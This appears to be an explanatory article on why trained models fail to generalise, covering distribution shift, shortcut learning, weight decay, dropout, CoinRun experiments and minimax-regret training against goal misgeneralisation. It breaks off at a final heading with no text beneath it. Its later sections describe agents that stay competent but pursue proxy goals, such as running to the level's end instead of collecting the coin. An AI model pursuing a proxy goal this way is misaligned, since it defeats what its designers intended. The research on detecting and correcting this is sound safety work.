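# Reducing generalisation failures with realistic simulation, larger and more varied data, and weight decay or dropout

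## What a generalisation failure is, and what each remedy changes

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to do well on data it was not trained on. A neural network computes its output from its input using numerical weights, often millions or billions of them. During training, the network processes many examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error on those examples. This procedure does not use the data that the network will process after training. If the network performs worse on that data, it has failed to generalise. Engineers commonly try one of three remedies: a more realistic simulator (for models that train in simulation), a larger and more varied training set, or a regulariser, which is a change to the training procedure that favours some solutions over others. Weight decay and dropout are two of the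 most common regularisers.

### Same source and different source

The training distribution is the source of the training examples, treated as a probability distribution over pairs of an input X and its correct answer Y. The test distribution is the source of the data on which people evaluate or use the model. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for methods that predict how models will perform on unfamiliar data, writes these as P^tr(X, Y) and P^te(X, Y). Distribution shift is a difference between the two. It can be slight, as in several shifted versions of CIFAR-10 that *ODP-Bench* includes. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the shift in these versions lies in how researchers collected the images. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and data from any other source are out-of-distribution, or OOD.

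People may say a model "works" because it fits its training set, which a lookup table could also do. They may mean that it does well on new samples from the same source, which practitioners check by holding out a random part of their data from training. Or they may mean that it does well on data from a different source, which neither of the other results guarantees.

The generalisation gap is performance on the training set minus performance on new data from the same source. It arises even without any shift in the data. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) explains that many apparent regularities in a small training set are accidents of sampling. A large network can overfit by learning those accidents along with the real pattern. A model with no generalisation gap can still do badly on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. For detectors of malicious prompts, *When Benchmarks Lie*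 (Fomin, 2026) reports a score of 0.997 on held-out samples from datasets used in training, but 0.912 on datasets absent from training. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, so the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 3 to 88 in 1,000.

### Why several rules can fit the same data

If nearly every training photograph of a cow shows it on grass, a network could learn to answer "cow" either when it detects a cow's shape or when it detects grass. Both rules fit the training set and pass a test on new photographs from the same source, but they give different answers for a cow on a beach. The example comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). Image networks have in fact failed to recognise cows on beaches, and one network labelled an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing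 sheep. Grass is a proxy, a feature that occurs with the intended one in training but may not occur with it later. (A goal can be a proxy in the same sense.) Much of the literature calls a rule that relies on a proxy a shortcut.

Geirhos and colleagues also built an example small enough to inspect completely. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left and the moons always at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout but no better than chance once the layout changed. The training pictures gave no evidence that shape was the intended rule. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position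 in an image, could not have learned this shortcut. Such built-in leanings, which come from both the architecture and the training procedure, are usually called inductive bias. When several rules fit the training data, inductive bias and chance determine which one the network learns.

Chance can affect how a model generalises. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random parts of training. The models scored equally well on held-out data from the same source but behaved differently on stress tests in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a second problem, in which relying on a proxy improves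 the ordinary test score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Choosing the model with the best held-out score solves neither problem, and in the skin-cancer example it favours models that rely on the ink.

Models that act, such as robots and game-playing agents, can fail under shift in two ways. In a capability failure the agent becomes incompetent, while in goal misgeneralisation it stays competent but pursues the wrong aim, even though the reward in training was correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both in one agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. The agent got stuck when its view was flipped upside down, but when its partner took a wrong order, it followed skilfully and collected repeated penalties.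 A remedy that only makes an agent more skilful may therefore fail to correct a wrong goal, or make matters worse, as *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out.

### What fidelity and data change

A more faithful simulator moves the training source closer to reality. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a policy (the rule by which an agent chooses its actions) trained in simulation runs in the real world. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey, call this the performance gap and define its size as

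|J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the total reward that policy π can expect, with later rewards counting for less. They keep it apart from the reality gap, the difference between the two environments themselves. Part of the reality gap lies in dynamics, that is, in what happens after an action. Simulators often treat robot limbs as perfectly rigid, reduce contact between surfaces to a few points, and leave out the way a battery's voltage sags under load. Another part lies in perception, in what the cameras and other sensors report. Physical fidelity concerns the dynamics, visual fidelity the appearance.

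A more realistic simulator narrows the reality gap by construction, but it narrows the sim-to-real gap only if the policy depended on what the engineers improved. A policy can also learn to exploit an unnoticed error in the simulator. Aljalbout and colleagues consider an exact copy of reality unachievable, and also unnecessary because a policy may tolerate the remaining differences.

Larger and more varied data change which situations training covers. Scale is the number of examples, and diversity is the range of conditions they span. More examples from the same source reduce the effect of chance in sampling, so they should shrink the generalisation gap, but they will not include cows on beaches if the source has none. In the stars-and-moons task, position would still predict the label as well as shape does after a million more pictures in the old layout, but a modest number of pictures with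 the shapes moved around would make position a bad rule. Geirhos and colleagues likewise argue that shortcut opportunities in real datasets do not disappear when the data merely grow by some orders of magnitude, and that even large and varied datasets usually contain many.

Domain randomisation trains a model across many randomly chosen simulator settings, so that reality is likely to fall within their range. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) divides these settings into visual ones, such as lighting and textures, and physical ones, such as masses and friction. Although the method uses a simulator, it has more in common with varying the data than with making the simulation realistic. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) used random textures that looked like nothing real, reasoning that with enough variety the real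 world might appear to the model as "just another variation".

### What weight decay and dropout change

Regularisers leave the training examples as they are. They alter which of the rules that fit those examples the network ends up with. Weight decay does this by shrinking every weight a little at each training step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L

Here w stands for the weights, L for the loss and ∇L for its gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The learning rate η sets the step size, and λ sets the strength of the decay. The term −η∇L is the ordinary training step. The factor (1 − ηλ) shrinks each weight by the same small fraction, so a weight stays large only if the ordinary training step repeatedly moves it away from zero.

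With plain gradient descent, this is equivalent to adding an L2 penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the loss, which grows with the squared size of the weights. The gradient of the penalty is λw, so the step becomes w − η(∇L + λw), which rearranges into the update above. The penalty applies only during training. Wang, Kevrekidis and Belkin (2026) train this way in *A Theoretical Analysis of Generalization Dynamics in Neural Networks under Gradient Descent*, and they leave the penalty out of the error they use to judge generalisation.

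The equivalence breaks down for adaptive optimisers, as Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proved. Adam, the best known of these, divides each weight's step by a running measure of how large that weight's gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, its contribution λw goes through the same division, and weights with large gradients shrink less than the rest. Loshchilov and Hutter's variant, AdamW, applies the decay outside the division:

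w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η · m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

where m̂ is a running average of the gradient, v̂ a running average of its square, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. On image classification this cut test error by about 15% in relative terms compared with Adam and an L2 penalty. Even momentum, which carries part of earlier steps over into the current one, is enough to break the equivalence, according to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025).

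Software libraries have often offered an L2 penalty under the name of weight decay, so two papers that report the same λ may have run different procedures. The rate of shrinkage is ηλ per step, so it depends on the learning rate η as well as λ. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as a typical λ for language models. With that λ and a learning rate of 0.001, weight decay multiplies the weights by 0.9999 at each step, and a weight whose loss gradient is zero takes about 6,900 steps to halve.

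Dropout works on the units of the network, the small elements that each pass a number on to the next layer. For each training example, and independently for each unit with output h:

- with probability p, replace h by 0;
- with probability 1 − p, replace h by h/(1 − p).

The result averages p · 0 + (1 − p) · h/(1 − p) = h, so the next layer receives the same input on average as it would without dropout. With p = 0.5, the surviving outputs double. After training, every unit stays on and the outputs need no rescaling. *Dropout* in the PyTorch software library follows this convention. In Srivastava and colleagues' paper, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so the same factor becomes 1/p.

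*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, 2012) presented the original version of dropout, which switched off half the units on each training example. This was meant to prevent co-adaptation, in which a unit becomes useful only in combination with several particular others. Such combinations can develop without dropout, and they tend to fit the training set but fail on new data. With dropout, any of the other units may be missing, so each unit has to be somewhat useful in many different combinations.

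The early evidence for dropout comes from tests on new samples from the same source as the training data. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Srivastava and colleagues cite an error of 1.60% for the best comparable network without dropout and report 1.35% for a somewhat larger one with it. Dropout brought no improvement with 100 or 500 training digits. With larger training sets the gain grew, then declined as overfitting became less of a problem.

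Whether a regulariser helps under distribution shift is a separate question, because the rule it favours may not be the intended one. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) shows that the shortest rule that fits the training data can be a shortcut, shorter than the true rule and correct on every training input. Small weights are not the same as short rules, but the same concern applies. For example, if grass is easier to detect than the shape of a cow, a preference for simplicity favours using grass to identify cows.

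### What to ask of an experiment

How much we can learn from an experiment on any of these remedies depends on what the researchers varied, what they held fixed, and whether the test was really out of distribution.

The remedies are hard to vary one at a time. Collecting more data usually brings in more conditions as well, so a gain credited to scale may come from diversity. A more accurate physics simulation takes more computation, which leaves less for training. Srivastava and colleagues found that a dropout network typically takes two to three times as long to train, so a comparison at equal training time may understate its benefit. A change of random seed can also alter behaviour under distribution shift, so a difference between two single runs is weak evidence of a remedy's effect.

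Whether a test dataset is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends on the model's training data, so the same photographs can be unfamiliar to one model and familiar to another. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, counts a dataset as OOD for a model if its content has negligible overlap with the model's training corpus. Where the developer keeps the corpus secret, the benchmark instead treats a drop in performance as the sign of a shift. This criterion is much weaker, because a test that is simply harder would also cause a drop. Any real room is OOD for a robot trained only in simulation, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a dataset is OOD for a model trained on a large, undisclosed part of the web.

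## CoinRun with new levels: the effect of more levels, weight decay and dropout

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and sometimes receives a reward, and the training algorithm makes the actions that led to reward more likely. In the 2010s researchers commonly tested such agents on the same game levels they had trained on, so an agent with a high score could have learned to play well in general or just memorised those levels. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to distinguish the two. They used it to measure how the number of training levels, an L2 penalty and dropout affect play on new levels.

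### The game and its level generator

CoinRun is a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level, and a single coin lies at the far right. Fixed and moving obstacles lie between them, and touching one kills the character. The agent is rewarded only for collecting the coin. An attempt ends when the character collects the coin or dies, or after 1,000 time steps. A very good player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level. The agent receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the character. Two small squares in a corner of the image show the character's speed.

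A program builds each level from a number called a seed. It picks one of three difficulty grades at random, which affects the number of sections in the level, their length and height, and how often obstacles appear. The same seed always gives the same level, and there are 2³² seeds (about 4.3 billion), so Cobbe and colleagues could choose exactly how many levels an agent trained on and test it on other levels with almost no risk of overlap.

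### More levels

The researchers trained agents on eight sets of levels, ranging in size from 100 to 16,000, and another agent on an unbounded supply of levels, about 2 million of which it encountered. Every agent trained for 256 million time steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. The researchers ran the experiment five times with fresh training sets. They measured the success rate, the share of 10,000 attempts in which the agent collected the coin, with no further training on the test levels.

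All agents trained for the same number of steps, so the experiment varies the number of distinct levels while holding the amount of training fixed. An agent with 100 levels had about 2.6 million steps per level, while an agent with the unbounded supply had about 130.

Cobbe and colleagues compared a three-layer convolutional network with a deeper one, known as IMPALA-CNN. The average success rates, in percent, were:

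| Training levels | Three-layer network, training levels | Three-layer network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 98.1 | 97.3 |
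| 12,000 | 89.1 | 86.4 | 98.1 | 97.5 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unbounded | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

Cobbe and colleagues describe overfitting as substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000. That description fits the three-layer network, whose generalisation gap was 12 points at 4,000 levels and just under 2 at 16,000. The deeper network's gap, however, was already below 2 points at 4,000 levels, and at 16,000 it was smaller than the variation between runs.

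The narrowing of the gap overstates how much play on new levels improved. For the three-layer network, the gap shrank by 31 points between 100 and 16,000 training levels, but about a third of this came from worse play on the training levels, presumably because there were too many to memorise. The choice of network also mattered a lot. The deeper network did better on new levels after training on 500 levels than the three-layer network did after 4,000, though it had no advantage when trained on only 100.

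CoinRun is a forgiving game, so a success rate of two thirds on new levels is less impressive than it may sound. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) presents Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games that includes a later version of CoinRun. In that version, a policy trained with its view of the game blanked out still earns half the maximum reward. This figure is only a rough guide, because the Procgen version leaves out the painted speed, which makes the game harder, but it suggests that the agents trained on 100 levels had learned little that carried over to new ones.

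The number of levels needed depends on the game. In a maze game from the CoinRun study, where the agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those and 87.5% of new ones. The gap closed at around 128,000 mazes. Across the Procgen games, agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of those games, adding levels beyond a certain number improved play even on the training levels. Cobbe and colleagues attribute this to the mix of difficulties, which acts as a curriculum if the agent can carry skills from one level to another.

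In another experiment, agents played a fixed sequence of levels, always starting from the first, much as in the older Atari benchmark. In most games, the agents became competent at the first several levels. But when the levels came in random order, it became clear that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

### Regularisers and added randomness on 500 levels

More levels are easy to get in CoinRun, but new data are expensive in most applications. Cobbe and colleagues therefore also tested how much regularisation helps when the training set stays small. They used 500 training levels, where the deeper network had a gap of 19 points, and tried L2 penalties of up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ and dropout probabilities of up to 0.25.

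An L2 penalty and dropout both noticeably reduced the generalisation gap. The best L2 coefficient was 10⁻⁴, and the best dropout probability was 0.1, far below the 0.5 of Hinton's original version. Dropout had the smaller effect, even though the researchers trained agents with dropout for 512 million steps, twice as long as agents with an L2 penalty, because they learned more slowly. The researchers used the Adam optimiser, with which an L2 penalty is not the same as weight decay, so the L2 result is only indirect evidence about weight decay.

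Data augmentation and batch normalisation also helped. The researchers augmented the data by covering random rectangles of each training image with random colours, a technique they compare to domain randomisation in robotics. Batch normalisation rescales each layer's outputs using their average and spread over the current batch of examples. Combining both with the L2 penalty gave only slightly better results on new levels than the best of the three alone. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the methods may address similar underlying causes.

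Adding randomness to the agent's behaviour in either of two ways improved generalisation more than any of the regularisers did. Cobbe and colleagues replaced the agent's chosen action with a random one at some fraction of the time steps, or raised the entropy bonus, a term in PPO's objective that favours spreading probability over several actions. These agents also trained for 512 million steps, so the comparison with the L2 penalty is not at equal training. The researchers expected the benefit to vary considerably between games. They had little success combining randomness with the other methods and did not know why.

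Random actions may help by pushing the agent off a memorised route, so that it has to learn what to do from many more positions in the same 500 levels. However, this kind of randomness does not help reliably. Cobbe and colleagues cite an earlier study of maze games, by Zhang and others, in which random starting positions and randomly repeated actions often failed to prevent memorisation.

### More from the same levels: results from 2026

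*Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2026) develops the idea of learning from more positions in the same levels. It uses a small game in which the agent must move to the centre of a cross. Each of the four training levels has a different background colour and starting arm, so on the shortest route the colour alone predicts the correct move and can act as a proxy for the intended rule. An agent trained with PPO mastered all four levels but failed on a new background. If the agent also practises from the other arms of each level, it sees every colour with every correct move. These extra positions are distinguishing cases, situations in which following the proxy gives a worse result than following the intended rule. An agent trained on them as well coped with the new background.

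Their method, Explore-Go, produces such positions automatically. Each training episode begins with a phase of random length in which an exploration policy moves through the level without using the reward. The agent takes over wherever this phase ends and learns only from what happens afterwards. Weltevrede and colleagues tested the method in Four Rooms, a grid game in which the agent must reach a goal through doorways. They trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others that differed in the goal or the doorways. Explore-Go improved results on the new layouts with PPO and with a second, quite different algorithm, even though the exploration steps counted towards the training budget and so left the agent with less data to learn from. It also helped in a three-dimensional labyrinth.

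When the agent explored more throughout training, without the separate phase, it covered more of the game but generalised less well. Weltevrede and colleagues think this is because the agent learns from inaccurate estimates of future reward, but acknowledge that their experiments do not fully isolate this cause. They did not test Explore-Go on CoinRun or the other Procgen games.

L2 penalties remain uncommon in reinforcement learning because they can lower training performance, according to *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026). Other regularisers may do better, such as the penalty favouring simple functions described in *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026). With 500 training levels in each of four Procgen games, this penalty improved the final results in three and sped up learning in the fourth.

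Generalising is still hard in some of these games. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) trained PPO agents on 200 levels of eight Procgen games and compared them with random play. In Heist, the agent collects coloured keys and opens locks to reach a gem. Training for 25 million steps instead of 8 million, with more copies of the game running in parallel, raised the average score on the training levels from 4.4 to 6.9 out of 10. The score on new levels stayed at about 3, roughly the same as random play.

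Keshari's results for CoinRun show that a gap can be misleading when read alone. After 8 million steps the gap was only 0.02 points out of 10, but the agents played about equally badly on training and new levels. They collected the coin in 57% of new levels when they drew their actions at random from the probabilities they had learned. When they always took the most probable action, they succeeded in 36% of levels, which Keshari could not distinguish from the 33% that random play achieves. These agents had far less training than those in the original study, so the low scores do not contradict its results.

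### New levels from the same generator

The test levels in the CoinRun study are new, but they come from the same generator as the training levels, so they share the same kinds of obstacle, artwork and rules of construction. The experiment therefore measures the generalisation gap, not how an agent performs out of distribution. Weltevrede and colleagues state that the same is true of Explore-Go.

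In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) trained agents on a single CoinRun level and then tested them with only the background changed. They set the L2 coefficient to 10⁻⁴ and the dropout probability to 0.1, the values that had worked best in the original study. All the agents had nearly mastered the training level. On new backgrounds, the success rate was 34.6% without a regulariser, 34.1% with the L2 penalty and 25.3% with dropout, although the dropout result varied widely over three runs. The success rate was 78.1% with Lee and colleagues' own method, which passes each image through a layer of random weights and redraws them throughout training so that colours and textures keep changing.

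The regularisers might have done better with other settings, and a single training level is an extreme case. But Lee and colleagues also ran a larger test, with 500 training levels that used half of the available artwork and 1,000 test levels that used the other half. Their method succeeded in 58.7% of the test levels, compared with 39.8% for the random rectangles from the original study. In both tests, variation in the feature that later changed helped most.

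Training language models on a wider variety of tasks has a similar effect. *RLVE* (2025) describes training models on programs that each generate one kind of problem and check the answers. Models trained on more kinds of problem did better on 50 kinds that were absent from their training. Each program could already generate unlimited problems, so *RLVE* concludes that more data alone is not enough.

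All CoinRun levels share the same artwork, and they all have the coin at the far right. An agent that has learned to run to the right-hand end of the level will therefore earn the same reward as one that has learned to look for the coin, on both training and test levels. None of the 2 million levels in the unbounded supply can distinguish between these two goals. Researchers found out which one the agents had learned only in later experiments, when they moved the coin.

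## CoinRun with the coin moved: which kind of variety corrects the goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained CoinRun agents with the coin in its usual place, next to a wall at the right-hand end of every level. They trained the agents with PPO for 200 million time steps on 100,000 levels, using a network similar to the deeper of the two in the original study. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin at a random reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. They still dodged the enemies and obstacles, so this was goal misgeneralisation rather than a capability failure.

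The agents' behaviour fits "run to the right", but they might instead have been heading for the end wall, where the coin had always been. PPO trains an actor, which chooses the actions, and a critic, which estimates future reward. Langosco and colleagues gave the critic 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An engineer who assumed that the wall was the proxy, and varied only the wall in training, might not have changed the actor's behaviour.

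### Moving the coin during training

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin at a random place in some of the training levels. They measured how often an agent missed a moved coin and ran to the end, and separately how often it died or got stuck. Moving the coin in 2% of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, greatly reduced the first kind of failure, and moving it in more levels reduced it further.

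Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment but widened the range of coin positions instead. When they spread the coins evenly over the rightmost 20% of the training levels, the agents learned to collect coins anywhere in a level. As a control, they tested the agents trained with the coin fixed at the end. These agents scored almost the same on test levels whether the coin was visible or not, so they had probably collected coins only by running into them on the way to the end. Langosco and colleagues' agents, however, missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that ignored it would have, even without any moved coins in training.

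A little variety was not enough in a maze game where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the agent went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner, and made the region larger from one training run to the next. Performance on mazes with the cheese anywhere improved as the region grew, but agents still used location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising.

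### Why 100,000 levels did not help

The original 100,000 levels differed in layout and obstacles, and the agents needed that variety to become good at the game. But running right led to the coin in every level, so no level could distinguish an agent that pursued the coin from one that just ran right. A million more levels from the same generator would not have changed this.

Langosco and colleagues give two conditions for goal misgeneralisation. Training must be varied enough to produce robust skill, and a proxy must agree with the intended goal in training but diverge from it later. Adding levels of the same kind helps to meet the first condition but does not affect the second.

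The two conditions do not guarantee that an agent will learn the proxy. Langosco and colleagues expect this when the proxy is easier to learn, either because it depends on simpler features or because it gives more frequent feedback. Their game Keys and Chests illustrates the second reason. The agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so an agent that readily collected keys did well. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

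Distinguishing cases can also be missing because training episodes are too short. Shah and colleagues built a grid game in which the agent earns rewards for apples, is penalised for colliding with monsters, and can pick up shields that destroy monsters on contact. They trained one agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters are almost always present and shields are worth collecting. In 200-step episodes, this agent often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. An agent trained on 100-step episodes of the same game had experienced it without monsters, and behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes.

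### A formal definition

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines distinguishing levels mathematically. Let R be the true goal and P the proxy goal. V_R(π; θ) is the expected total reward of policy π in level θ under the true goal, with later rewards counting for less, and V_P(π; θ) is the same quantity under the proxy. A policy is optimal for a goal in a level if no other policy has a higher expected total reward under that goal in that level.

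- A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for P is also optimal for R.
- A level is C-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for P falls short of the best possible result for R by more than C, that is, V_R(π; θ) < max V_R(π′; θ) − C, where the maximum is over all policies π′.

The number C measures how much reward an agent can lose by following the proxy. Training on a non-distinguishing level can never discourage an agent from following the proxy perfectly, because doing so also earns the full reward on that level.

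Moving the target does not always make a level distinguishing. If the cheese is far from the corner but walls seal it off, every policy earns nothing under the true goal, so the agent cannot learn anything about cheese from that level. The words "at least one" in the second definition also matter, because an agent heading for the corner may run into the cheese on its way. Even a distinguishing level therefore does not penalise every agent that follows the proxy.

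### How a rare distinguishing level can go unlearned

Standard reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest average reward over the training levels. In practice, training stops short of the best possible average, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues call the permitted shortfall ε. They write α for the share of training levels that are C-distinguishing, with the rest being non-distinguishing, and β for the share in use. They scale the rewards so that the total for a level lies between 0 and 1.

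Their Theorem 1 states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy whose average reward in training is within ε of the best possible, but which in deployment is optimal for the proxy and falls more than βC short of the best possible result for the true goal.

To prove this, they construct a policy that follows the proxy in every level. In non-distinguishing levels it loses nothing, by definition. In a distinguishing level it loses at most 1, because of the scaling. Its average loss in training is therefore

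loss ≤ (1 − α) · 0 + α · 1 = α ≤ ε.

In use, the policy loses more than C in a share β of the levels, and so more than βC on average.

For example, let α = 0.02 and ε = 0.05, and suppose the best possible average reward in training is 0.90. A policy that follows the proxy everywhere averages at least 0.88, so it counts as near-optimal, since the threshold is 0.85. If every level in use is distinguishing with C = 0.7, the same policy loses more than 0.7 on average, which is most of the available reward.

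Training can leave a proxy in place even when α is larger than ε. If following the proxy causes an average loss of s in each distinguishing level, the loss in training is αs, and the policy stays within the tolerance whenever αs ≤ ε. With s = 0.25 and ε = 0.05, up to 20% of levels can be distinguishing. This may explain the result in the maze where the cheese was always near the corner. Many of those levels were distinguishing, but a mouse that went to the corner first and searched from there would have lost little time in each.

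Theorem 1 shows only what is possible, because it leaves out the inductive bias that determines which near-optimal policy training finds. It is therefore consistent with the CoinRun result, where 2% was enough. Training may have come within 2% of the optimum, or the network may have easily learned to look for coins once some levels rewarded it for doing so.

### How large the share had to be in three grid games

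Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the theory in three grid games modelled on those of Langosco and colleagues, each set in a maze of 13 by 13 cells. Throughout training, each agent played new levels drawn from a fixed mixture, a form of domain randomisation. The share of distinguishing levels in the mixture ranged from 0.001% to 10% across agents, with 0% and 100% for comparison. They then tested the agents on levels from the distinguishing generator.

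| Game | True goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing levels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing levels and pursued the proxy goal competently on distinguishing ones. Their low rewards were therefore due mainly to the wrong goal, not to a lack of skill.

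These thresholds depend on the game and even on how the agent perceives it. In Cheese on a Dish, the researchers gave the agent six copies of the dish's position and only one of the cheese's, to make the dish easier to learn. With one copy of each, ordinary training was fairly robust even when distinguishing levels were rare. Adding copies of the dish's position made ordinary training much more likely to produce an agent that pursued the dish. So there is no reason to expect 2%, or even 10%, to be enough in general.

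More training on the same mixture helped a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, agents trained beyond the usual 200 million steps gradually stopped pursuing the dish. This fits Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce ε. When distinguishing levels were even rarer, extra training had diminishing returns, and 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training achieved less than most of the regret-based methods did in 200 million.

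### Training on the levels with the most regret

Regret-based methods increase the share of useful levels during training. The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best possible result and what the policy achieves:

G(π; θ) = max V_R(π′; θ) − V_R(π; θ).

Minimax-regret training minimises the agent's worst-case regret over mixtures of levels. An adversary, another part of the training program, chooses the levels where the current agent's regret is highest. If the agent ignores the cheese and goes to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is reachable but not in the corner. The adversary therefore selects more of those levels, and the agent trains on them until it learns to go to the cheese. Its regret on those levels then falls, and the adversary moves on to others.

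Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested two existing methods that approximate this procedure. The simpler one, prioritised level replay, alternates between two kinds of round:

1. In a search round, the program generates new levels from the ordinary mixture. The agent plays them without learning from them, and the program estimates its regret in each. Levels with high estimates go into a store of 4,096 levels and displace those with low ones.
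2. In a training round, the agent plays levels from the store and learns from them, and the program updates their regret estimates.

The second method, ACCEL, also edits the levels the agent has just trained on. It makes a series of small random changes, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point, and stores the edited levels whose estimated regret is high. One useful level can thus lead to many similar ones.

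An adversary that simply looked for low rewards would not work, because it would favour impossible levels. These give the lowest reward, but their regret is zero because no policy could do better. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried such an adversary in Cheese in the Corner, levels with unreachable cheese usually made up about 80% of the store, and ordinary non-distinguishing levels about 18%. The resulting agents did badly even on levels with the cheese in the corner.

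### The guarantee and the results

Theorem 2 gives minimax-regret training a guarantee that ordinary training lacks. If a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average reward under the true goal is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of levels from the same level space.

The proof assumes the agent can see the whole level. Some policy then plays every level optimally, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero loses at most ε in any level, and so at most ε on average over any mixture of levels, whatever the share α. In the earlier example, the proxy-following policy loses more than 0.7 in the distinguishing levels, so its worst-case regret is more than 0.7 however rare these levels are in training, and a tolerance of 0.05 rules it out.

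The guarantee is weaker if the agent cannot see everything that matters, because some regret may then be unavoidable. It also assumes that the adversary always finds the worst mixture. If it doesn't, the bound gets worse in proportion to the adversary's error.

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing levels, and some needed even fewer. Ordinary training needed about 10%. The most reliable combination was ACCEL with exact knowledge of the best possible result in each level. It was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

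These methods took about twice as long to run as ordinary training (80 minutes instead of 40 in the two cheese games) because the agent also has to play levels it does not learn from. They also did not always produce a fully robust agent. When the researchers tried 122 cheese positions in one maze, keeping the walls and starting point fixed, some agents failed to collect the cheese in certain positions.

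### When the regret estimates are wrong

Computing regret exactly requires knowing the best possible result in each level. The researchers could work this out for their small mazes, although in Keys and Chests it meant comparing 21,600 orders of collecting keys and opening chests for each level. For most realistic tasks, nobody knows the best possible result, so a practical alternative is to estimate regret by subtracting the agent's current average reward in a level from the highest reward it has ever earned there.

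This estimate failed in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and only three chests, so the agent was unlikely to earn a high reward in them by chance. If an agent has never done well in a level, its best result there is low, so the estimated regret is small even when the true regret is large. The adversary therefore did not favour the levels that the agent most needed. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than both ordinary training and the simpler replay method. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that ACCEL's greater flexibility was a disadvantage because it gave the biased estimates more influence over the choice of levels.

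Theorem 2 still holds in such a game, but the method no longer approximates the procedure the theorem applies to. This is a serious limitation, because the tasks in which an agent rarely succeeds by chance are often those where good training levels are hardest to choose by hand.

### Whether designers must know the proxy in advance

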